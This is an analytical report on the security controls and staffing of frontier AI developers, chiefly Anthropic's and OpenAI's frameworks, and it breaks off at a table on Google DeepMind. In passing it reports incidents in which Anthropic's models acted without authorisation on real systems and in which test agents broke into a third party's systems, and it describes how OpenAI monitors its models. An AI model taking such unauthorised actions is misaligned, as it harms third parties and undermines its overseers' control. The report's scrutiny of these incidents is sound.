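| Control | Main kind of cost | What an outsider could price |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | One-off engineering, then slower research when staff move large files | Very little |
| Second person's approval for access to weights | Slower research, with two employees' time for each request | Security keys, but not the number of requests |
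| Only approved software on company devices | Licences, and recurring staff work to approve programs | Licences |
| Extra review and signing of code changes | Slower research, and computing power where Claude helps with the review | Very little |
| Central logs, automatic alerts and decoys for intruders | Recurring staff work and data storage | Some software, but not the analysts |
| Separated networks, encryption and verified software builds | One-off engineering, with upkeep | Very little |
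| Office security and guest management | Recurring staff work or contractors | Guards, roughly, from local wages |
| Penetration tests, rewards for reported flaws, and audits | Recurring fees to outsiders | Standard certifications, roughly |

Most of the controls that an outsider can price are cheap. Suppose a company of 1,000 people pays $200 a year per person for laptop security software and buys everyone two $50 security keys. That costs $300,000 in the first year, less than one technical employee at the rates assumed earlier. The expensive items are the analysts who read the alerts and the hours that researchers lose to approvals, and nobody outside Anthropic can count either. Anthropic wrote that its changes to code review did not significantly reduce "engineering velocity", partly because it used Claude for routine reviews, but it published no measurement.

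Other companies also bear part of the cost. Anthropic says partners that host its models must have equivalent controls, including insider protections, audit logs and penetration tests. Anthropic presumably pays for some of this through its cloud bills, where it would not appear as security spending.

It is also unclear how thoroughly Anthropic applied the controls. It listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, but did not say how many there were. An exception is a machine, person or project to which a control doesn't apply. Each one saves money or time but leaves a gap. The admission makes the report more believable, since a company writing only to impress would have left it out. But because of these exceptions, readers can't estimate a control's cost by assuming it covers the whole company.

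### The 5.2% figure

In the report's only direct statement about staffing, Anthropic wrote that 5.2% of its employees already worked in "security and security-adjacent roles", just inside the 5–10% it had forecast.

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so 5.2% would be 49 people, and probably somewhat more by May 2025 because the company was growing. At $0.5 million to $1 million each, 49 people would cost roughly $25 million to $49 million a year. With a workforce of 940, moving just three people out of the "adjacent" category would have taken the share below 5%. Anthropic didn't explain whom it had counted, so it's unclear whether the company had built up its team to meet the forecast or had defined the category broadly enough to reach it.

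Anthropic also wrote that the 5.2% was "fulfilling this commitment to resourcing". It treated its own forecast as the requirement, and so avoided the harder question of whether about 49 people were enough to run more than 100 new controls.

### Who decided that the standard was met

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the standard. Staff first had to write a Safeguards Report making the case that it had. The two officers then had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Neither the board nor the Trust had to agree before the company went ahead.

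The same two officers propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve, so they were responsible both for proposing the narrower scope of 14 May and for judging whether the company met it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also oversees whether the policy gets sufficient resources, so a finding that security was understaffed would have been partly a criticism of the officer's own work.

In its glossary, Anthropic defined a Safeguards Report as a document "attesting" that its safeguards meet a standard. In auditing, an attestation is an independent party's signed finding that a company meets a stated standard, so a report that a company writes about itself doesn't qualify. Anthropic published a redacted version of its report on safeguards against misuse, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), but does not appear to have published the equivalent for security.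 It also held independent certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor checks over several months that a company's controls operate as described, and ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages information security. These certifications are good evidence of a functioning security department, but they don't test whether a criminal group could steal Anthropic's model weights.

A reader can conclude from the decision alone that two senior people were willing to put their names to a claim that some of their own staff could check. That is some evidence that security was adequate, but its strength depends on how willing they were to refuse approval when it wasn't. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of these reports when it released a model, so a refusal that only delayed a release might never have become public. If, to use invented figures, the officers would approve 95%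 of adequate security programmes and 70% of inadequate ones, their approval would raise a reader's confidence that a programme was adequate from 50% to only 58%. Anthropic introduced outside review of some Risk Reports in 2026, but this decision had no such review.

### One label with several costs

Anthropic has used the name ASL-3 for quite different amounts of protection. In its first policy, from 2023, the level included some defence against states. By version 2.1, the only state attacks it covered were untargeted ones, and version 2.2 no longer required protection against employees with access to the weights. Each change could considerably alter the cost of meeting the standard.

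Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic guarded against employees with access by having a colleague check their commands, and that this took half an hour a day per employee. With 50 such employees, the checking would take 125 hours a week, or about three full-time posts. With 500, it would take about 31 posts, well over half the size of a 49-person security team. After version 2.2, Anthropic could drop all of this checking and still meet the standard, unless it needed the checks to stop outsiders.

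When Anthropic announced the activation, it promised to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders, so it may have kept paying for some of these controls voluntarily. Its current commitment doesn't require it to return to the older scope. In version 3.4, Anthropic identifies the ASL-3 protections it will maintain by linking to the May 2025 announcement, which makes the narrower standard the baseline.

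## Anthropic's dated security goals since 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to meet a specific security standard when a model crossed the matching capability threshold, whatever other developers were doing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, ended this requirement for future models. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but for stronger protections it now mostly sets dated goals.

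### Company plans and industry recommendations

For each capability threshold, the policy's table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk low.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Security recommended for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
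| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly RAND SL4 |
| Automate the work of large research teams | "Moonshot" security research, and central logs that AI checks for threats | Roughly RAND SL4, plus protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

For models that could replace weapons experts, the two sets differ widely. ASL-3 doesn't cover attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically, while a system at SL4 should usually stop a leading state agency's standard operations. For models that automate research, Anthropic plans research projects and monitoring but doesn't name any attacker that its defences should stop.

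Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation for models that help with known weapons, but makes no such prediction for the two more demanding thresholds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz inferred that Anthropic presumably doesn't expect to meet those.

The SL4 recommendation also depends on international politics. Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If the most capable states joined such a regime, developers could follow the recommendation with weaker and presumably cheaper security.

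### Why Anthropic replaced requirements with goals

Anthropic argued that if it paused to improve its safeguards while less careful developers continued, the world could end up less safe. It had also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. It considered defining the higher security levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

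Part of Anthropic's argument was about cost. It wrote that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", without giving a figure, and that higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. For example, it quoted RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible". But Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry, and SL5 is meant to stop attackers who can spend up to a hundred times as much on an operation as those SL4 should stop, so the quotation doesn't show that SL4 is impossible. Anthropic's announcement gives no estimate of what SL4 would cost.

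thezvi objected that the new policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change its goals and can release a model without having met them. This matters for security budgets. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week, and weak security would hold it back for five weeks. If the policy blocks the release until the security is fixed, spending up to $500 million to fix it in time makes commercial sense. If the company has only missed a public goal, the cost is mostly embarrassment, and the head of security has a much weaker case for the money.

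The old requirements were less firm than this example implies. Anthropic changed the ASL-3 standard to exclude employees with access to model weights eight days before it had to meet the standard. But a change like that needed the board's approval. The current policy still requires board approval for changes to its own text but doesn't mention it for changes to the Roadmap.

Anthropic relies on making its goals public, which it hopes will act as a "forcing function" on departments with different managers. All full-time employees receive the unredacted Roadmap, and Risk Reports must cover any goals the company missed. Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because the company couldn't achieve it.

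### The moonshot research goal

Anthropic's "moonshots" are ambitious and possibly unconventional research projects on how to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's archive page *Previous goals* contains each version of the goal.

| Goal set on | What Anthropic set out to do | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | Choose and start one to three projects | 1 April | Announced on 2 April that two had started |
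| 2 April | Finish phase 1 of a mock secure research environment | 15 May | Postponed on 5 May |
| 2 April | Build a prototype of provable inference | 30 September | Reported as achieved on 19 October |
| 5 May | Finish the same phase 1 | 30 September | Reported as broadly achieved on 19 October |

The February goal was easy to meet because it required starting only one project. Anthropic listed seven candidates, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a system in which even its own researchers would never handle raw weights. It chose the mock secure research environment, a very small imitation of how its work would run under extreme security. The design included isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security.

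Provable inference, which wasn't on the list, means signing a model's outputs so that the company can trace them to a particular set of weights. If an intruder altered the model, its outputs would no longer match those weights.

Phase 1 of the mock environment was to produce an inventory of the required components and a "preliminary analysis of costs and timelines". That analysis would be the closest thing to a security budget in any of these goals, but Anthropic's public account of the results contains no cost figures.

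Ten days before the May deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September because it had decided to "focus the relevant resources" on the general hardening of its systems, a separate goal that it expected to bring larger safety benefits. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

By October, Anthropic was more optimistic. It had built prototype environments and an inventory of controls, had begun using some of those controls, and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". But it had not focused on the physical security controls, "in favor of other work". It said it had broadly achieved the "substantive components" of the goal, wording that left Anthropic to decide whether physical security counted as substantive.

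The provable inference project left clearer evidence of engineering work. Anthropic's prototype runs on the systems that serve its models. While developing it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, the text fragments that its models read and write, and the signing has caught one harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks "provable" suggests too narrow a method. It has published some of the research, which its *Frontier Red Team* page lists as "Progress on provable inference for large language models". A small group of specialists could probably have done all of this, so the project is weak evidence of the security department's size.

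Anthropic removed the moonshot goal from the Roadmap in October and set no new date for this kind of research, although its policy still promises such projects. The research may still be continuing. When Anthropic dropped a goal on data retention in May, it described the work as "a major project" that would continue through other internal processes.

### Was security short of staff?

A lack of money probably didn't hold up phase 1. Suppose the inventory and cost analysis needed six people for six weeks. At $1.3 million per employee per year, roughly Anthropic's average in the third quarter of 2026, the work would have cost $0.9 million, or about 0.05% of the company's personnel bill for that quarter. Anthropic was more likely short of engineers who already knew its systems well, or of attention from the managers directing them, and a company can't add either in a few weeks.

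There is some evidence that security was short of such people. Anthropic set a deadline for what was largely a planning exercise and postponed it only 33 days later, and five months later it was still putting other work ahead of physical security. It moved resources from one security project to another and didn't mention moving anyone from products or model research. That suggests the security department had to manage, at least for a while, with roughly the resources it already had.

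There is also a good case that Anthropic set its priorities sensibly. Research into isolated networks does little for a company while an intruder can still get in through a neglected server. Even a well-staffed department would have had reason to delay the project if the early discussions had made it look less promising. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributed that summer's incidents, in which the company's models acted without authorisation on real computer systems, partly to "a failure of operational security". That supports the decision to work on ordinary security first, though it also suggests that it had been getting too little attention.

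These explanations are compatible, and most likely Anthropic made a reasonable choice because it had too few of the right people. The postponement is only weak evidence that its security department is understaffed. If, to use invented figures, 60% of understaffed security departments and 40% of well-staffed ones would have postponed the project, a reader who saw a 50% chance that Anthropic's was well staffed should lower that to 40%. It would be unfair to count even this against Anthropic when comparing it with a developer that keeps its schedule private, since that developer could postpone the same work without outsiders knowing.

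### General hardening by July 2027

The goal that took priority, "Leveling up across the board", is to achieve "a strong majority" of Anthropic's list of key security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic describes the work as getting a large number of small things right, because an attacker will look for the weakest point. thezvi noted that the goal came with many details, but Anthropic has redacted parts of the Roadmap, and outsiders can't tell how much of the list is redacted.

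Even with the full list, the share of items completed would be a poor measure of effort. If 16 of 20 improvements each took one person two weeks and the other four each took a year, a company that finished only the 16 small ones would have completed 80% of the list with 13% of the work. The remaining four might well include the weakest points, since the hardest problems tend to stay unsolved longest.

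On 19 October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and expands its "bare-metal" deployments, which run software directly on machines without a cloud provider's usual layer. In its own buildings, Anthropic has to pay directly for guards, cameras and hardware checks that would otherwise be included in its cloud bills. Its recorded security spending could therefore rise considerably without its models becoming any safer.

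The new goals also require more work by the same date. Anthropic said in May that it was accelerating the hardening, but the July 2027 target was already on its Roadmap then, and Anthropic hasn't moved it earlier. It may have expected its security team to grow, or it may be counting on being able to skip some items, since the goal requires only "a strong majority" of them.

More seriously, the deadline may come too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have met most of its goals by then, and those it names include the moonshots and the central logs but not general hardening. Anthropic could therefore have the models it considers most worth stealing several months before it finishes the basic work of protecting them.

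As of late November, the latest entries in the Roadmap's change log were from 19 October. On 30 November, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic was delaying its next model by six weeks. The delay was a separate decision that no Roadmap goal required.

### Matching a competitor's better security

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match or exceed a competitor's standard if it has strong evidence that the competitor has introduced a significantly better protection than its own, and if it could introduce that protection "at comparable (or lower) effort or cost". It wouldn't necessarily delay a model to do so.

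The condition has an odd effect because it compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's rather than with the benefit. Suppose Google could add a protection for $5 million because it already owns the necessary hardware, while Anthropic would have to spend $25 million. The promise wouldn't apply, even if the protection were well worth $25 million. But if another developer spent $500 million on a different protection and Anthropic could copy it for the same amount, the promise would apply as long as the improvement was significant, even if the benefit per dollar was small.

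It is reasonable not to expect a young company to copy everything a much larger one does with existing infrastructure, but the condition makes the promise weakest where a competitor's advantage comes from years of earlier investment.

The promise may also rarely take effect, because developers publish so little about their security. Anthropic would struggle to get strong evidence that a competitor had better protection, and it would have to make a guess about the competitor's spending that nobody outside the company could check. An employee could still reasonably ask for the comparison, and Anthropic would need an estimate of its own costs to answer.

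The appendix makes stronger promises for two other situations. Anthropic will delay its own work as needed if it is clearly ahead in developing a model that can automate AI research, or if all competitors with such models have strong protections. thezvi pointed out that these promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker protections. A developer in that situation is under the most pressure to move people from security to products, and the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to resist that pressure.

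### Security in the August 2026 Risk Report

Risk Reports are a better source than the Roadmap for protections already in place. The policy requires Anthropic to keep its practices in line with what a report describes, or to disclose noteworthy changes. The August 2026 report covers the company's position up to 15 July.

Its appendix on model weights restates the limits of ASL-3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with newly discovered attack methods. This is a useful admission about Anthropic's own security, but the company can know much less about its competitors' defences.

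Anthropic also expects protection to get harder. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies in quality, and its models are improving faster than its defences. Theft becomes more attractive as the company blocks easier ways to copy its models, such as training a rival model on Claude's answers. If this is right, a security team that stayed the same size would give less protection each year. Protection could decline without Anthropic breaking its promise to maintain ASL-3, because the company commits to the rigour of its measures and says it can't assure "a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

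The appendix lists ten controls. Several are familiar from May 2025, while others are more specific, such as making people with powerful cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour. The blog ai.rud.is found that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers can't tell which controls have limitations or how serious those limitations are. The blog's account of the appendix mentions no staff numbers or spending.

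The report describes an incident that offers rare evidence of how the security team works. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, but they did not get any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so it evidently had capable people available to respond. But by then the contractors had had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, and detecting this sooner might have required more analysts or only better alerts.

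Risk Reports can also be wrong by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters protect against misuse rather than theft of model weights, but their failure affects how far readers can trust the reports. Anthropic had to correct its February report because it hadn't considered the contractors' platforms a source of risk, and it expects other unknown gaps. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, no outside reviewer was required to look for such gaps in August, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review. Anthropic's policy had required it to share the unredacted February report with all staff with regular clearance, but the filters stayed off until April.

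## OpenAI's security controls in the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework

While Anthropic now mostly sets itself dated goals, OpenAI still requires a list of security controls once a model is capable enough. In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI calls this list the "High standard". Its sixteen entries cover most of what a competent security department does, but they contain no deadlines, response times or staff numbers, and OpenAI doesn't say which attackers they should stop.

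### What triggers the High standard

A model needs the High standard if it crosses the High threshold in any one of three areas. In biology and chemistry, it would have to give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon. In cybersecurity, it would have to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. In AI self-improvement, it would have to help each of OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024.

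All three thresholds trigger the same list of required controls, so only the first crossing adds any. Readers can't infer that security spending has risen when OpenAI announces that another model has reached High.

OpenAI requires security controls while it is still developing a model, earlier than most other protections, because a thief can take an unreleased model too. Safeguards against misuse, for example, only have to be ready before release. The earlier requirement probably makes the standard more expensive to meet, because the controls have to cover the research systems where many employees need to work quickly.

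For self-improvement, security is the only thing OpenAI requires at the High level. It says the next level, Critical, will require "large-scale safety research, operations, and security investments", and that it must have made significant progress on them by the time it reaches High. This is the closest the framework comes to a statement about staffing or spending. It implies that spending has to rise, but gives no amount or starting point. OpenAI doesn't consider itself to have reached High. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scores 78% on a test of 41 real bugs from the company's research, which is still below the level that would indicate High.

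### The missing standard for Critical

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of Critical models until it had specified safeguards and security controls for them. OpenAI expected to do this before it had such a model, but it developed Astra first. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It promised stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". Later that month it announced a rewrite of the framework, but it had not published the new version when it released Astra on 3 September.

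OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards, but apparently no new framework, so the most dangerous model it has released still has no published security standard.

OpenAI may still have met its own rule with an internal document, because the rule requires it to specify the controls but not to publish them. In August OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger security requirements for its research, and it paused Astra work that didn't meet them. But a company that writes its own standard and doesn't publish it could simply describe the security it already has.

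OpenAI gave better evidence of spending when it wrote that the new requirements had taken substantial engineering work and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures, but the claim is believable because OpenAI also postponed training runs, which a company is unlikely to do just for appearances.

It is less clear how much of this effort went into preventing theft. On 1 September OpenAI said Astra could cause severe cyber harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised actions. OpenAI didn't list theft separately, although a thief could run Astra without the company's monitoring. Some of the work helps prevent both theft and unauthorised actions, since a network that stops a model from reaching the internet also makes it harder to copy the weights out. But isolating a model does little to prevent theft by an employee who has permission to open its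 files.

In the system card's two-paragraph section on security controls, OpenAI mentions dedicated measures to detect and prevent theft of model weights, and names three programmes: Detection and Response, Threat Intelligence, and Insider Risk. Each presumably has staff, but OpenAI doesn't say how many, and one person could run a programme.

### The sixteen entries

The list is probably binding, though this isn't entirely clear. OpenAI put it in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards and warned readers not to treat those as definitive. But it introduced the security entries with "We will require the following practices", and this more specific sentence should probably take precedence.

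The table classifies each entry by its main content. The last column indicates whether an outsider who knew that OpenAI had met an entry's wording could tell how thoroughly it had done so.

| Entry | What OpenAI requires | Kind of statement | Can a reader tell minimal from thorough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Systematic analysis of outside and inside attackers | Process | No. One analyst's memo could qualify, as could a research team's work |
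| Review of threat models | Regular updates as threats change | Process | No. OpenAI gives no interval |
| Validation of controls | Regular internal and external assessments, with reports to leadership | Process | No. The reports go to OpenAI's own leaders |
| Layered defences | Several barriers, including physical security, separated networks and encryption | Control | Partly. Each barrier must exist, but could be weak |
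| Zero trust | Checks on users and devices even inside the company's network | Control | No. OpenAI only has to "embrace" the principles |
| Least privilege | Access only for people whose work requires it | Control | No. OpenAI decides how many people that is |
| Identity and devices | Multi-factor login and managed devices for employees | Control | Mostly. An auditor could count the exceptions |
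| Secure development | Automated code analysis, security reviews and penetration tests | Control | No. The reviews could be brief |
| Change management | Authorisation, testing and records for all changes | Control | Partly. An auditor could find unapproved changes, but not careless approvals |
| Supply chain | Reputable sources and continuous vetting of suppliers | Control | No. A questionnaire might count as vetting |
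| Monitoring and incident response | Continuous monitoring of logs, with staff on call at all hours | Control | Only whether someone is on call |
| Vulnerability management | "Consistent patching" of known flaws | Control | No. There is no deadline for a patch |
| Adversarial testing | Simulated attacks, and encouragement for outsiders to report flaws | Control | No. OpenAI could test for a week or all year |
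| Independent audits | Regular checks by outside auditors | Process | Partly. A certificate shows that an audit took place, but its scope may be narrow |
| Transparency | Findings and key metrics shared internally and summarised publicly | Process | Partly. Anyone can look for the summaries, but OpenAI chooses the metrics |
| Oversight | Management oversight of the security programme | Process | No. Almost any company would qualify |

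Of the sixteen current entries, ten are mainly controls, six are mainly processes, and none is mainly an outcome statement. OpenAI writes that its practices should protect against "external and internal adversaries", but that phrase covers everyone from amateur hackers to foreign intelligence services. In the 2023 beta version, OpenAI stated an aim, promising to tailor security to risky models "to prevent model exfiltration", meaning theft, but none of the current entries mentions model theft.

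OpenAI lists possible tests beside its safeguards against misuse, such as how long it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but not beside its security controls. It says its method for security is similar, which suggests that it has internal tests and pass marks for those controls too. Publishing a few of these tests and pass marks would tell readers more than adding another sixteen entries to the list of controls.

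In 2025, OpenAI promised to limit access and review it regularly. After the Hugging Face incident in 2026, it reconfigured its research systems to "reduce standing privileges", the permissions that people and programs hold all the time, and it was still improving its collection of security logs. OpenAI may have followed its list of security controls throughout, because the list never specified how few permissions were enough. Stronger models had also made the old level of protection less adequate.

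### Two ways to staff incident response

The control most directly about staff requires OpenAI to monitor security logs continuously and to have "24x7 on-call staff" respond rapidly to incidents. Two companies could meet this requirement while spending very different amounts.

At the first, software scans the logs and sends serious alerts to a phone. Eight engineers who also have other duties take turns carrying the phone for a week each. Handling the alerts takes 10 hours in an average week and maintaining the software takes another 20, for a total of 30 hours, or three-quarters of a full-time job.

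The second company has four people on duty at all times. That requires 4 × 168 = 672 hours of work a week. If each person works 34 hours in an average week, after allowing for holidays, illness and training, the company needs 20 people. It employs another 20 to improve the alerts, search for intruders the software has missed, investigate incidents and manage the team.

| | Phone rota | Staffed operations centre |
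|---|---|---|
| People who take part | 8 | 40 |
| Full-time posts | 0.75 | 40 |
| Yearly cost at $0.5m–$1m per post | $0.4m–$0.8m | $20m–$40m |
| Time before someone examines an alert at 3 a.m. | 45 minutes | 5 minutes |

The second company uses 53 times as much staff time as the first, but both monitor their logs continuously and have someone available at every hour. The word "rapidly" doesn't distinguish the two companies either, since many businesses would consider 45 minutes quick.

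Whether the extra staff make the weights safer depends on the other controls. In the earlier example of an unrestricted connection, a thief could copy a terabyte in 13 minutes. The operations centre might stop that theft, but the on-call engineer would arrive too late. With a strict limit on outgoing data, the same theft would take 11 days, and either the centre or the engineer could stop it. A small team with a strict limit could therefore protect the weights better than a large team without one.

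AI may also narrow the gap. OpenAI expects its models to "soon drive most security work". If a model can investigate an alert as well as an analyst can, the first company could use models in place of many of the analysts it lacks, for the price of computing power.

A response time is better evidence about staffing than "24x7" is, and in August OpenAI published one for the system that monitors its models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Each of the three teams therefore needs someone available who understands the work well enough to make that judgment. With very few people, a company would often have to stop valuable research because it couldn't clear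 an alarm in time.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

OpenAI described its security again in May 2026, in the companion framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. The main improvement is that the two-page security chapter describes protections as already in place, whereas the 2025 list sets out what OpenAI "will require". OpenAI writes that it encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, and that its access controls include multi-party approval. In 2025 it had written only that access "may require additional approvals". The chapter is somewhat better evidence that the controls exist, because a false account of current practice is riskier for OpenAI than an overoptimistic plan, especially in a document with a legal purpose.

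The Frontier Governance Framework is also more specific about standards. In 2025 OpenAI said its practices would align with frameworks such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. It now reports ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, and says its programme also aligns with ISO 27017 (cloud security) and ISO 27018 and 27701 (personal data). These certificates are weak evidence of a large budget, because software companies with a few dozen employees can obtain them.

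OpenAI says it tests its security with simulated attacks, penetration tests and scans for known flaws, but doesn't say how often. It also says it screens employees and contractors, which the 2025 list doesn't mention. Some of the wording is still loose. For example, OpenAI says it "may" monitor and log decisions to grant access to an unreleased model's parameters through an internal interface.

The chapter gives no budget, headcount or share of staff for security. OpenAI writes that it takes "a risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively", a statement general enough to apply to nearly any company. The only figure related to staffing is the availability of incident response, which OpenAI gives as "27/7/365", presumably a misprint for 24/7/365.

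The Frontier Governance Framework also doesn't require stronger security for more capable models. It sorts models into three tiers of risk, and its top tier for cyberattacks has almost exactly the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but its security chapter adds no controls for that tier. Only the Preparedness Framework ties stronger security to more capable models, and its published requirements stop at High.

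OpenAI is clearer about legal responsibility than about who controls security spending. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for complying with the Californian law and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible for complying with the European code. Its chief information security officer is one of seven officers or groups that may propose changes to the companion framework, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI must reassess the document at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days.

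Decisions about resources still follow the Preparedness Framework. A committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, can recommend "longer-term changes or investments" that future models will need. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. These powers provide a check on underspending, but neither framework requires regular reports to the board on security costs.

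Later events are a reason for some caution about the descriptions. In May OpenAI wrote that it ran models in sandboxes (isolated environments) with outgoing connections restricted "by default". That summer, agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into a third party's systems. The description could still have been accurate, since a default allows exceptions, but the isolation wasn't good enough. OpenAI also listed encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as a new protection for Astra, but it had already said in May that it encrypted weights. It may have extended or strengthened the encryption, but readers can't tell how much of this work was new.

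### Criticism of the wording, and a defence

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman of the watchdog site AI Lab Watch called the High standard "super vague". He thought the general directions were fine, but wrote that "it's impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". He also found nothing very ambitious in the security controls and, more importantly, nothing that would hold OpenAI accountable.

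He is right about the security level. A company could satisfy all sixteen entries at either RAND's SL2 or its SL4, and SL4 should stop attackers with a thousand times the budget of those SL2 should stop. His complaint about accountability is slightly too strong, because OpenAI does promise outside audits and public summaries. But it doesn't say which standard the auditors should apply to model weights, or when the summaries will appear.

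Stein-Perlman also considered misuse for biology and cyberattacks relatively low-stakes when a company offers its models only through its own servers, because the company can withdraw a model after the first small abuses. That argument assumes that nobody steals the weights, since the company can't withdraw a stolen copy. If he is right about misuse, the vagueness of the security section matters more.

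There is a reasonable case for flexible wording. Attackers could use a detailed list of controls, and OpenAI withheld parts of its internal report on Astra's safeguards for that reason. A detailed list can also become outdated. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its isolation and monitoring within weeks, which would have been harder if its policy had prescribed the old arrangements. A company can also weaken a precise requirement, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its insider clause eight days before it had to comply.

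These are good reasons not to publish exact methods, but they don't explain why OpenAI hasn't named the attackers it intends to stop. It could name them and still change its methods whenever it liked. OpenAI has also published figures about other safety work. In its system card, it estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip. At an assumed $1 to $2 per hour, that would cost $200,000 to $400,000. The estimate leaves out the models that carried out the attacks and doesn't cover protecting weights, but it shows that OpenAI can disclose how much of a resource it uses without explaining its defences.

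### Adjusting to a rival's weaker safeguards

OpenAI has reserved the right to relax the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

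The reasoning is easiest to follow for misuse, because refusing dangerous help achieves less if anyone can already get it from a rival's model. The reasoning applies to theft only when the rival's model is about as capable as OpenAI's and just as easy to obtain, since otherwise a thief would still want OpenAI's.

OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the clause covers security. It treats "safeguards" and "security controls" as separate in some passages but uses "safeguards" for both in another. But security controls are the only requirement at the High level of self-improvement, so the clause must cover security there, or it would have nothing to adjust.

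If the clause does cover security, the spending required today may not continue. Suppose the controls cost $40 million a year, and that in each year after the first there is a 20% chance that OpenAI uses the clause and halves the cost from then on. Even with this fairly high chance of a large cut, expected spending over three years is about $109 million ($40 million + $36 million + $32.8 million), only 9% less than the $120 million OpenAI would spend if the requirement were permanent.

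The effect would probably be smaller, because the same security protects customers' data and OpenAI needs much of it to keep its certificates. Extra approvals for researchers, or computing power for monitoring, would be easier to cut. The condition that OpenAI's security stay ahead of the rival's might not prevent such cuts. If the rival had published its weights for anyone to download, almost any protection of OpenAI's weights would meet the condition.

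The duty to announce an adjustment is useful because it would show outsiders when OpenAI had used the clause. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause when it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. But competitors can also influence its decisions less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards, whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival's weak protections led the group to accept cheaper measures from the start, OpenAI might never have to announce an adjustment.

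## Google DeepMind's use of RAND security levels

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google matches each dangerous capability with a security level based on RAND's scale, and each level implies how strong an attacker it should stop. But Google commits to few specific controls for reaching a level and gives no staffing or spending figures. OpenAI, by contrast, lists security controls without naming the attackers they should stop.

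### The level for each capability

Version 3.1 has five critical capability levels. The table describes them in that version's terms and shows the security level that Google recommended in each of the last three versions.

| What the model can do | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Why Google doesn't recommend more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
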